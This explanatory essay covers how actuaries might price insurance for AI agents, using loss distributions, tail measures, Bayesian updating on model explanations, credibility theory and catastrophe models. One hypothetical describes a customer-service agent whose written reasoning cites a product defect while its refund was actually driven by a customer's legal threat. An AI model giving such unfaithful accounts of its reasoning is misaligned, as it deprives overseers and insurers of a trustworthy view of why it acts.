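# Which kinds of model explanation would change an actuary's loss estimate

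## What is in a loss estimate, and what counts as an explanation of a model?

An actuary estimates what uncertain future events will cost, usually for an insurer that has to set a price before it knows how much it will pay in claims. The resulting loss estimate is a probability distribution for the losses of one policy, or of a portfolio of policies, over a period such as a year. The mean of this distribution is the expected loss, and its tail contains the rare, very large losses.

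Insurers have begun to make such estimates for the harm that AI systems do. Eling, Jia and Wang (2025), in *Insights*, report a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which more than 90% of businesses said they needed insurance specific to generative AI. Eling and colleagues also judge the losses hard to predict and potentially severe, with little history from which to model them. An actuary with so little history has reason to examine the AI system itself as well as claims records, and researchers have several ways of explaining why a model does what it does. Whether any of those explanations would change the loss estimate depends first on what goes into the estimate.

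### From tasks to an expected loss

A hypothetical online retailer runs its customer service on an AI agent, a language model with permission to look up orders, send messages and issue refunds. The retailer buys a policy that pays when the agent's mistakes cost it money, for example through refunds it did not owe or promises it has to honour. The relevant public incidents listed in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) include the February 2024 ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

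The actuary starts with exposure, the amount of insured activity. In homeowners insurance, one unit of exposure is one house insured for one year (Werner and Modlin, *Basic Ratemaking*, 2016), while US workers' compensation typically uses payroll. For an AI agent, the actuary has to choose a unit. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 53* (2017), which guides US actuaries in estimating future costs, calls for a unit that is strongly related to cost and practical, which may mean that it can be measured objectively and verified easily. Completed tasks fit fairly well because the retailer can count them in its logs, but some tasks put more money at risk than others, as refunding a sofa does compared with quoting a delivery date. Zhu argues that pricing should consider what the agent has permission to do as well as revenue.

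Suppose the agent performs 1 million tasks a year. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, say one claim per 20,000 tasks, or 50 claims a year. Severity is the average cost of a claim, say $4,000. Then:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × severity = 1,000,000 × 1/20,000 × $4,000 = $200,000 a year

That comes to 20 cents a task. Werner and Modlin do the same calculation for an insurer with 2 million exposures, 100,000 claims and $300 million of losses, and get a frequency of 5%, a severity of $3,000 and a cost of $150 per exposure. With records like those, the actuary only has to divide, then adjust for changes since. The retailer's insurer has no such records, so its "one in 20,000" and "$4,000" are judgements, and an explanation of the agent could affect either.

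Even a mean can leave out some possible losses. The same board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007), which covers unpaid claims from past events, allows a central estimate to omit conceivable extreme events if nobody can reliably estimate what they add. Its *Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 30* (2024), a draft on profit margins in pricing, would let an actuary correct for a model that captures the tail badly by adding a contingency provision, which counts as expected loss and not as profit.

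### The risk load and the tail

A premium of $200,000 would cover only the retailer's losses in an average year. The insurer also has to cover its expenses and a risk load, which is the part of the premium above expected loss that pays for uncertainty and for the capital held against bad years. *Risk Loads for Insurers*, a 1990 paper, compares two policies with the same expected loss of $1,000. The first carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, which gives a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $9,950. The second has a standard deviation about three times as large, which is what a 0.1% chance of a $1 million loss would give. If the insurer sets the risk load at 0.5% of the standard deviation, it charges $1,050 for the first policy and $1,158 for the second, before expenses.

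Standard deviation reflects losses both below and above the expected amount, while value at risk (VaR) and tail value at risk (TVaR) measure only the high losses. VaR is the amount that a year's total loss has only a small, stated chance of exceeding, such as 1 in 200. TVaR is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of years.

Suppose the actuary cannot decide between two descriptions of the retailer's agent. In the first, the agent makes isolated mistakes, such as a wrong refund or a bad promise. In the second, it makes fewer isolated mistakes, but about once in ten years a hidden fault, perhaps a misreading of the returns policy, causes the same mistake in many conversations before anyone notices. The table lists the losses in ten equally likely years under each description, in thousands of dollars.

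| Year, from best to worst | Scattered mistakes | Rare repeated fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 60 |
| 2 | 140 | 65 |
| 3 | 160 | 70 |
| 4 | 180 | 75 |
| 5 | 190 | 80 |
| 6 | 200 | 80 |
| 7 | 220 | 85 |
| 8 | 240 | 90 |
| 9 | 260 | 95 |
| 10 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Mean | 200 | 200 |
| 90% VaR | 260 | 95 |
| 90% TVaR | 300 | 1,300 |

Both columns have a mean of $200,000. The 90% VaR is the smallest figure that losses stay at or below in nine years out of ten. It makes the agent with the hidden fault look much safer, because that agent's bad year falls just beyond the 90% cutoff. TVaR averages the worst tenth of years, here a single year, and reverses the ranking. A 95% VaR would also capture the fault, but even a once-in-200-years VaR can miss a fault that occurs once in 500 years.

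VaR can also mislead when an insurer combines policies. If each of two independent agents has a 4% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, the 95% VaR of each is zero, but the chance of at least one loss is nearly 8%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is $1 million. TVaR avoids this problem. Major and Mildenhall (2026), in *Introduction to Capital Modeling and Portfolio Management*, consider the problem more academic than practical. They note that insurance regulators nearly everywhere except Switzerland use VaR, which is easier than TVaR to estimate and to check against results. TVaR also does not exist for distributions with tails so thick that they have no mean.

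The tail directly affects the price. Suppose the insurer holds enough money to pay the 90% TVaR, and its investors want a 10% annual return on the part of that money above the expected loss. The risk load is then $10,000 if the mistakes are scattered and $110,000 if the agent has the hidden fault. (A real insurer would do this calculation for its whole portfolio, and at a far more remote level than one year in ten.) So evidence that moved the actuary between these two cases could change the premium by $100,000 without changing the expected loss.

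### What learning about the system can reduce

Even if the actuary knew that the "scattered mistakes" column was exactly right, next year could still cost $110,000 or $300,000. This chance variation is process uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in the distribution, such as whether the agent errs once in 20,000 tasks or once in 10,000. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the distribution, such as which of the two columns describes the agent, or whether the right one is a third that nobody has thought of.

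Process uncertainty is what remains once the actuary knows the distribution, so further study can't remove it. It persists even when the insurer has a perfectly accurate model, as Gutterman (2017) notes in *Risk and Uncertainty*, a chapter for the International Actuarial Association. An insurer can reduce it by pooling. The uncertainty per policy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of policies, so pooling 100 independent retailers cuts it to a tenth. Parameter uncertainty shrinks as the actuary gathers experience and understands the risk better, provided that the underlying conditions stay stable. Those conditions may change for an agent whose supplier can replace the model behind it.

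A small calculation separates the two. If claims arrive independently at a known average of 50 a year, the yearly count has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, and the once-in-200-years count is about 70. Now let the actuary be unsure of the rate, and think averages of 25 and 75 equally likely. The mean is still 50. The variance is now the average process variance plus the variance of the two possible means:

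50 + 25² = 50 + 625 = 675

The standard deviation rises to 26 and the once-in-200-years count to about 95. An actuary who ignored the doubt about the rate would underestimate the tail, a bias that Major and Mildenhall describe as well known. Evidence that settled the rate would remove the 625 from the variance and leave only the process variance. The policy might not become cheaper, because the rate could turn out to be 75.

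Gutterman notes that the split between the kinds of uncertainty depends on the model in use and can change as understanding improves. Suppose an investigator finds that the agent errs almost only on orders paid for with gift cards. Failures that had looked like pure chance are now partly predictable, which seems to shrink process uncertainty. But the gain came from reducing model uncertainty, because the actuary replaced one model with a better one that treats gift-card orders separately. Some chance variation remains in the new model, as it did in the old.

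Uncertainty about a loss estimate can itself add to the price of insurance. Glenn Meyers explained the reasoning behind a risk load formula that Insurance Services Office, a US supplier of advisory insurance rates, adopted for its 1991 filings. Unlike the office's earlier formulas, it accounted for parameter uncertainty. Under such a formula, evidence that only narrows the range of plausible rates can reduce the risk load.

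Pooling depends on policyholders failing independently. Gutterman cites mortgage risks in the financial crisis as a case where people wrongly assumed independence. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. For example, 100 retailers that each match the "rare repeated fault" column have an expected total loss of $20 million a year. If the faults occur independently, about ten retailers have their bad year in any given year, and the total stays fairly close to $20 million. If all 100 agents run on one model and share one fault, the total is about $8 million in nine years out of ten and $130 million in the other. Zhu expects portfolios of AI agents to have a catastrophe component of this sort on top of ordinary losses, because many policyholders depend on the same model providers and cloud platforms.

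### Four kinds of evidence about one agent

An insurer may have two models to explain, the agent and its own statistical pricing model, and they are easy to confuse. The pricing model turns the number of tasks, the agent's refund limit and other facts into a premium. If a regulator asks why that model produced $310,000 for this retailer, the answer explains the insurer's arithmetic but not why the agent issues refunds. The agent's behaviour causes the losses, so an explanation has to cover that behaviour to change the loss estimate. The same techniques can be used on both models, though, so an experiment on a pricing model may still expose a weakness in a technique that people also apply to agents.

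Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent to take back a $4,000 sofa 45 days after buying it, although the retailer accepts returns for only 30 days. The customer's message mentions a lawyer. The agent issues the refund, and the retailer takes a loss.

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a model's output. One simple way to calculate it is to delete an input and run the model again. The agent issues the refund with a probability of 90% when it receives the full message, but 30% when the sentence about the lawyer is deleted, so that sentence scores 60 points. Deleting the purchase date shifts the probability by 2 points, so the date scores 2.

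A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. In this case, the agent writes that the customer has described a manufacturing defect and that defective goods are exempt from the 30-day limit, so a refund is due.

A circuit is a set of components and connections inside the model that researchers think carries out an identifiable computation. Their diagram of it might show one group of units that responds to legal threats and is strongly connected to a second group that makes the refund command more likely. The diagram might also show that the units that track the returns policy are only weakly connected to that second group. To test the diagram, the researchers switch off the units that respond to legal threats and check whether the model still issues the refund.

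A track record is a count of successes, failures and near misses, together with the exposure over which they occurred. A figure such as one in 20,000 might come from 3 wrongful refunds in 60,000 test conversations. An actuary could not use the 3 without the 60,000. Counts from tests are also not insurance claims, and Zhu makes the same reservation about the safety evaluations that AI developers publish.

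A track record doesn't explain an agent's mechanism, but it is included with the other three because an insurer with a limited budget for investigating the agent may have to choose between them. The insurer could commission a circuit diagram or pay for another 60,000 test conversations, and it would want to know which would change its loss estimate more.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, whether an attribution, written reasoning or a circuit, matches the process that produced the model's output. The agent's written reasoning cites a defect in the sofa, but the attribution and the circuit both point to the lawyer. If those two are right, the written reasoning is unfaithful, even though a claims handler would find nothing odd in it. The attribution could be wrong because deleting a sentence leaves a message unlike the ones customers send, and the circuit could be wrong because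 its diagram omits most of the network.

A completely faithful explanation of this refund would identify what triggered it, but to estimate losses the actuary would still need to know how often customers mention lawyers, how much the agent gives away when they do, and whether other retailers' agents react the same way. An explanation that may not be faithful could still be useful to an insurer if it tends to look different for flawed agents than for sound ones.

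## When does a piece of evidence change a loss estimate?

Evidence should change a loss estimate only if it is more probable under one loss rate than under another. Suppose the retailer's agent writes a clear paragraph of reasoning before every refund. Reading a few of these may make the agent seem easier to understand, but if agents that misapply the returns policy write equally clear paragraphs, their clarity tells an actuary nothing about how often this agent will cost the retailer money.

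The likelihood ratio measures that difference. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is flawed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is sound. Evidence with a ratio below 1 should lower the estimate, and evidence with a ratio above 1 should raise it. At exactly 1 the estimate should stay where it was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the size of the change:

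odds of a flaw after the evidence = odds of a flaw before it × likelihood ratio

The formula has no term for how well anyone understands the system. An alarm that nobody can interpret may have a ratio of 8, and an elegant diagram may have a ratio of 1. (An actuary with more than two loss rates in mind multiplies the probability of each rate by the probability of the evidence under that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.)

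### A 5% chance of a hidden flaw

A hypothetical bank lets an AI agent release about 1 million payments a year and wants insurance against one event, in which the agent sends $100 million to the wrong people. The actuary thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw. A flawed agent has a 10% chance of causing the loss in any year, and a sound one has a 0.1% chance. Then:

yearly chance of the loss = 5% × 10% + 95% × 0.1% = 0.595%

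expected loss = 0.595% × $100 million = $595,000

The flaw is unlikely, but it accounts for $500,000 of the $595,000 expected annual loss. The 99.5% TVaR, which is the average loss over the worst 0.5% of years, is the full $100 million because 0.595% of years have a loss.

Now the bank hires examiners, who study the agent and either clear it or decline to. The actuary knows from their earlier work that they clear 90% of sound systems and 20% of flawed ones, so a clear result has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, or 0.22. It may help to picture 1,000 agents like the bank's. Of the 950 sound ones the examiners clear 855, and of the 50 flawed ones they clear 10. That leaves 10 flawed agents among the 865 with a clear result, or 1.16%. For one of these agents:

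yearly chance of the loss = 1.16% × 10% + 98.84% × 0.1% = 0.214%

The expected loss falls to about $214,000. Loss years now make up less than half of the worst 0.5% of years, so the TVaR drops to about $43 million (0.214/0.5 × $100 million). If investors again want a 10% return on the difference between the TVaR and the expected loss, the risk load on this policy alone falls from $9.9 million to $4.3 million, a much larger cut than the one in the expected loss.

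The examiners decline to clear the other 135 agents, of which 40 are flawed. An agent in this group has a 30% chance of a flaw and an expected loss of about $3.03 million, five times the actuary's original estimate. So the bank risks a higher estimate when it commissions the report. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible revised estimates average $595,000, the same as the original. This is true of any evidence the actuary has yet to see: the possible revised estimates must average to the current one. An explanation that could never raise the estimate therefore can't lower it.

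The next table keeps the examiners' 90% rate for sound systems and varies how many flawed ones they let through.

| Flawed systems cleared | Likelihood ratio of a clear result | Expected loss if cleared | 99.5% TVaR if cleared | Expected loss if not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | $214,000 | $43 million | $3.03 million |
| 80% | 0.89 | $542,000 | $100 million | $1.04 million |
| 90% | 1.00 | $595,000 | $100 million | $595,000 |

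Examiners who clear 80% of flawed systems barely change the expected loss and leave the TVaR unchanged. In this example, the TVaR starts to fall only when the likelihood ratio drops below 0.8, which requires the examiners to clear fewer than 72% of flawed systems. If they clear 90% of both flawed and sound systems, the actuary should ignore their verdict, however detailed or interesting their report is. Even a perfect examination would leave an expected loss of $100,000 and a TVaR of $20 million, because a sound agent still causes the loss once in a thousand years.

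The starting probability matters as much as the report. An actuary who gave the flaw a 20% chance would start with an estimate of $2.08 million. A clear result from the best examiners in the table would lower it to about $621,000, which is still more than the first actuary estimated before any examination.

### Four requirements

The $214,000 figure assumes that the evidence has known error rates, is relevant to the loss event, covers rare conditions, and remains valid for the whole policy period. Real evidence may not meet these assumptions.

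The likelihood ratio depends only on the examiners' error rates, so the actuary needs to know them. Researchers can measure these rates by planting flaws in test systems and counting how many the examiners miss, as some have done for audits of models, but test systems are few. Suppose the examiners clear two out of ten systems with planted flaws. The best estimate of their miss rate is still 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Across that interval, the expected loss after a clear result ranges from roughly $115,000 to $410,000.

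The error rates also have to account for every step between the examination and the actuary, including the bank's choice of which reports to forward. If the bank commissions five independent examinations and forwards only a favourable one, a flawed agent has a 67% chance of producing at least one favourable report. An actuary who knew how the report was selected would put the expected loss at $438,000, compared with $214,000 for one who didn't.

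Evidence is relevant only if the examiners look for the flaw that causes the loss. Suppose half of the flawed payment agents misread account numbers and half obey forged instructions, and the examiners check only for the first flaw. Agents with the second flaw then pass as often as sound ones. The examiners clear 55% of flawed agents overall, and the expected loss after a clear result is $408,000. Even an entirely correct explanation is irrelevant if it describes how the agent formats a payment message but the loss comes from its choice of payee.

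Large losses often need an unusual trigger. If a flawed agent misdirects money only in a situation that arises once in 10 million payments, a bank that makes 1 million payments a year has roughly a 10% chance of encountering it in a year. A test of 60,000 ordinary payments has only a 0.6% chance of including it, so a flawed agent passes almost as often as a sound one, and a pass lowers the expected loss only from $595,000 to $592,000. A year without a loss is also weak evidence, because nine in ten flawed agents would get through it. Testers can do better by searching for the trigger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, distinguishes performance evaluations, which estimate how often a system fails in expected conditions, from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system and which is relevant to rare, large losses.

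Finally, the evidence has to remain valid until the policy ends. If the agent's supplier replaces the underlying model halfway through the year, and the new version has the same 5% chance of a hidden flaw as the old one had before the examination, the clear result lowers the year's expected loss by only half as much, to about $405,000.

### Do explanations help people judge a model?

The bank's examiners had known error rates. An explanation has error rates only once someone reads it and reaches a verdict, so the rates depend on the reader as well as the explanation. Researchers have run many experiments on what readers do with explanations.

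*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an early and large study, reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some participants also saw the model's complete formula, with the dollar value it gave to each feature. A visible formula is about as faithful as an explanation can be. People who saw a formula with only two features were better at guessing the model's predictions, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them.

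The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This result is awkward for someone estimating rare losses, because the formula helped people predict the model's ordinary behaviour but hindered them on the unusual case.

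Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews and to answer law-school admission questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, meaning its estimated chance of being right. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or, for the law-school questions, a short written argument. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate without an explanation and 88% accurate with an explanation of the predicted answer. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve on this. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations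 helped by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes unaided.

Both experiments used models far simpler than current AI agents, but studies of explanations by large language models have mostly found the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. The AI gave either a prediction alone or one with a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed accuracy, but the explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing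 the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence went up.

Two recent studies published enough detail to calculate a likelihood ratio, which accuracy figures alone don't give. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged the AI's answer. For the ratio in the last column, the evidence is a participant accepting the AI's answer, and the flaw is that answer being wrong.

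| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.90 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.78 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.77 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.72 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.69 |

People who read the AI's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. This is slightly more favorable than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning persuades people without informing them. But the evidence is weak in every row. If the bank's actuary had a verdict with a likelihood ratio of 0.72 rather than the examiners' 0.22, the expected loss would fall from $595,000 to $461,000 instead of $214,000. The ranking of the explanations is also uncertain,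 because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments in rejecting wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them understand the AI. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the AI's actual reasoning helpful least often, 56.5% of the time. When they found that reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they became suspicious, and 67% of their judgements were right.

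Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants read one chain of thought about a moral question with a picture and said whether it contained an error. Some chains were intact, and the researchers had altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Readers flagged 15.5% of the intact chains, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 for a contradiction, which is fairly good evidence, but only 2.5 for a missing step. When a reader flags nothing, the ratio for a missing step is 0.72, which is weak evidence that no step is missing. Missing steps were also the most common error the researchers found in unaltered model reasoning.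 A confident tone lowered the odds of a flag by nearly 40%.

Someone who wants an explanation to reassure can exploit these weaknesses. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a 41-person experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust a faulty model when it came with a misleading explanation, although the model made the same wrong decisions either way. A policyholder who chooses which explanation the insurer sees has an interest in picking a reassuring one.

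Some experiments have found that explanations help. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), actionable explanations significantly raised users' scores, though users' opinions alone might have suggested that these explanations were no better than empty ones. So people can rate an explanation either higher or lower than its quality warrants, and it would go too far to conclude that explanations don't work in general.

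An insurer might give the explanations to another AI system instead of a person. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which five language models tried to predict how a target model would behave if its input changed. The target's ordinary explanations of its behaviour didn't improve their predictions. After researchers trained the target to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

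### What would move an actuary

Most of these participants were members of the public who judged single answers within minutes. Actuaries have training, more time and a different task, and may read explanations better. But they also have their own reasons to find an explanation reassuring.

A dislike of vague probabilities can raise the price an actuary recommends. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the failure probabilities were ambiguous than when they were precise. Part of such a surcharge can be justified when many independent units share an uncertain failure rate, as with the retailer's uncertain claim rate. But the actuaries' prices also departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under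 risk, when either all units fail or none do. The warranty is then a single bet, and only the average probability of losing it should affect the price.

The bank's policy is also a single bet. Its yearly chance of a loss is 0.595% whether the actuary is certain of that figure or has averaged it from 10% and 0.1%. An explanation that made the actuary more comfortable with the 0.595% and did not change it should leave the price of this policy alone. If actuaries treat AI systems as they treated the warranty, though, it might well lower the price. (Even where a narrower range of plausible rates would reduce the risk load, evidence can narrow it only with a likelihood ratio other than 1.)

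The actuarial profession also expects explanations. In interviews by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), participants described efforts to keep AI-based analysis explainable to actuarial reviewers, senior managers and regulators. They were talking about models they use in their own work, so their comments don't show that an explanation is evidence about somebody else's payment agent. One participant in *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), an interview study at an insurer, felt more comfortable with a traditional pricing formula because they could compare the prediction, the observed value and the exposure at every level. That preference rested partly on a track record, which supplies two of the three items.

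The closest study to a direct experiment is a thesis by Wu (2024), *Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*. Wu showed 40 actuarial professionals a model that predicts motor insurance claims, first with established charts and then with SHAP values, a common form of feature attribution. The participants rated their own understanding and answered true-or-false questions about which factors mattered and how. Their self-rated understanding did not rise significantly with SHAP. On questions about how each factor affects the prediction, scores with SHAP differed significantly from scores with the older charts. Wu interprets this difference as favouring SHAP, but the subtraction as the thesis describes it would favour the older charts. The study had no control group, and its published test statistics fit 29 participants, not 40. Without these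 problems, it would still have shown only whether actuaries understood a pricing model, because Wu did not ask them to estimate losses from an AI system or check whether they could tell a flawed model from a sound one.

People can also make the opposite mistake of passing up a helpful explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. In one experiment, participants undervalued explanations that made their decisions more accurate, because they failed to see how the explanation would combine with what they already knew. In another, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted the predictions but avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination. In one version of the task, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than participants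 with neutral pay, according to a summary by the Harvard research institute D3. An underwriter whose bonus depends on the volume of policies sold might have a similar motive not to open an examiner's report.

There appears to be no published experiment in which actuaries or underwriters received an explanation of an insured AI system and then estimated the losses from it. Researchers could run a simple one by planting flaws in half of a set of agents, giving some underwriters only the test results and others the test results with an explanation, and asking each for an expected loss and a 99.5% TVaR. If the explanation lowered the estimates for flawed and sound agents by the same amount, it would not have helped the underwriters tell them apart.

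## How do actuaries price risks with almost no loss history?

Insurers covered nuclear reactors, hurricanes and computer attacks long before they had enough large losses to average. Their actuaries made up for the missing data with other policyholders' experience, expert judgement and models of how damage occurs. Knowing how damage occurs matters a great deal in some of these methods and hardly at all in others.

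### How much weight a short record deserves

Credibility is the weight an actuary gives a risk's own experience against wider information, such as the average for similar risks. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published the best-known formula for it in 1967:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × wider average

Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the amount of experience, for example in years, and k is the expected process variance divided by the variance between risks. Expected process variance measures how much a typical risk's results change from year to year by chance, and variance between risks measures how much their true averages differ. If the chance variation is large compared with the differences between risks, k is large and a short record gets little weight. A record k years long gets a weight of one half.

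Suppose half of all retailers' agents average 25 claims a year and the other half average 75. The two variances are then the 50 and 625 calculated earlier, so k is 50/625, or 0.08 years, and a single year's record gets a weight of 93%. If a new agent causes 30 claims in its first year, the actuary should expect 31 or 32 in its second.

The bank's payment agent is much harder to learn about. Suppose that 5% of such agents have the hidden flaw, with the same yearly chances of a $100 million loss as before (10% if flawed, 0.1% if sound). The process variance averages 0.00545 and the variance between agents is 0.000466, so k is 11.7 years. One year without a loss gets a weight of 1/12.7, or 7.9%:

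estimate = 7.9% × 0 + 92.1% × 0.595% = 0.548%

The expected loss falls only from $595,000 to $548,000. If the agent causes a loss in its first year, the same formula raises the estimate to 8.4%, or $8.4 million.

An actuary can apply this formula without knowing why agents fail. Knowing why helps mainly in choosing the wider average, because someone has to decide which other agents resemble this one. Actuaries normally estimate the formula's k by following many comparable risks for several years. Nobody has done that for a new technology, so someone has to choose k by judgment.

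US insurers of nuclear power plants had to make this choice. McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* describes a rating plan that five actuaries drew up for policies starting in March 1972. By the end of 1971, the insurance pools had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses, the largest of them about $3.5 million. But they were writing policies with limits of $100 million, so one accident could cost more than twice all the premiums they had earned.

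The actuaries gave full credibility to the first $5 million of every loss. They gave anything above that a credibility of P/(P + K), where P was the premium earned over up to 20 years and K was $500 million. They chose K so that the large-loss record would get a weight of one half only after the pools had earned a substantial volume of premium, rather than calculating it from variances. They expected the pools to have earned about $500 million by 1982.

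In McClure's worked example, the pools have earned $48 million and have had no loss above $5 million. Expected losses are 66.4% of premium, half of them below the $5 million line and half above it. Losses below the line have come in as expected, at 33.3% of premium, and the large-loss record gets a weight of 10%:

(33.3% + 10% × 0 + 90% × 33.2%) / 66.4% = 0.951

Rates therefore fall by 4.9%. Full credibility for the large-loss record would have cut them by half. Because that record gets little weight, a single $50 million loss in 1972 would also have raised rates by only 6.0%, while $12 million of losses with none above $5 million would have raised them by 12.7%.

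### Borrowed experience and expert judgement

The even split between smaller and larger losses was also a judgement. The actuaries looked at large fire losses, which suggested that well under half of the expected cost should lie between $5 million and $100 million. The engineers and underwriters they consulted thought that radioactive contamination made a catastrophe much more likely than in an ordinary fire, so the actuaries settled on 50%. They changed the price because of an argument about how losses happen, though nobody had data to show that 50% was better than 40% or 60%.

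Under the Actuarial Standards Board's standard on credibility, No. 25, actuaries should look for experience that resembles the risk in frequency, severity or other characteristics, and should not use experience that they cannot adjust to fit. It also lets them assign full, partial or zero credibility by professional judgement, without a rigorous mathematical model. An actuary pricing the retailer's agent might borrow data on mistakes made by human customer-service staff. That could work for isolated wrong refunds but would be a poor guide to the tail, because 500 clerks are unlikely to start misreading the returns policy in the same way on the same night.

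When no analogy fits, actuaries can ask experts. In one structured method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first give ranges for quantities that the analyst already knows or will soon learn. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer in only four cases out of ten is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 such tests. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. An expert with poor ranges gets little weight, however persuasive their account of the mechanism. The method's weakness is that the test questions have to resemble the real one, and nobody has a track record of estimating events that happen once in 200 years.

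### How a catastrophe model fills in the missing losses

A coastal town may have a hundred years of weather records that include no direct hit from a severe hurricane. A catastrophe model uses four components to estimate the losses such a hit would cause.

| Component | What it supplies | A hypothetical town |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How often winds of a given strength arrive | 0.5% chance a year of 200 km/h winds |
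| Exposure | The insured property and its value | 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each |
| Vulnerability | The share of value lost at that wind speed | 20%, or $60,000 a house |
| Financial loss | What the insurer pays under its policies | $50,000 a house after a $10,000 deductible |

The storm would cost the insurer $50 million, and the expected loss is $250,000 a year. A real model repeats the calculation for many thousands of simulated storms to produce a distribution of losses and calculate its value at risk (VaR) and tail value at risk (TVaR).

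The 0.5% comes from storm records for the whole coast. Suppose ten storms of this strength have crossed a 500 km stretch of coast in a century, each bringing its worst winds to a strip 25 km wide. The town's yearly chance of a hit is then 10/100 × 25/500, or 0.5%. At that rate, a century of the town's own records has a 61% chance of containing no hit. Actuaries can use records from the rest of the coast for physical reasons: hurricanes draw their energy from warm seawater, and nothing about the town's stretch of shore deflects them. Physics also helps actuaries estimate the risk from storms stronger than any on record, because meteorologists know how a storm's central pressure relates to its winds, how sea temperature limits its strength and how quickly it weakens over land.

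Modellers can check most of these components separately by comparing simulated landfalls with historical ones, simulated winds with instrument readings, and damage curves with claims from past storms. In 1995, Florida set up a commission to review the hurricane models that insurers use to set rates. Its reviewers include meteorologists, engineers, statisticians, computer scientists and actuaries.

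Under the actuarial standard on catastrophe models, No. 38, an actuary needs a basic understanding of the model but not a meteorologist's expertise. The actuary must separately determine that appropriate validation has occurred, so even an actuary who understands a physical model still has to ask whether it has been right. The actuary also has to decide how far to rely on experts and whether the model suits the purpose. Under the broader standard on modelling, No. 56, actuaries who use other people's models should understand the models' main sensitivities and limitations.

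Catastrophe models have been wrong, often because their builders left out a way that losses could occur. Early modelled estimates for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 fell well short of the insured loss, partly because much of the damage came from flooding after the New Orleans levees failed, and partly because insurers had supplied poor data on buildings. The modelling company Risk Management Solutions then consulted a small panel of hurricane scientists and raised its hurricane frequencies for the next five years. No major hurricane made landfall in the United States from 2006 to 2016. The panel may have been unlucky, but it takes a long time to check a forecast of rare events.

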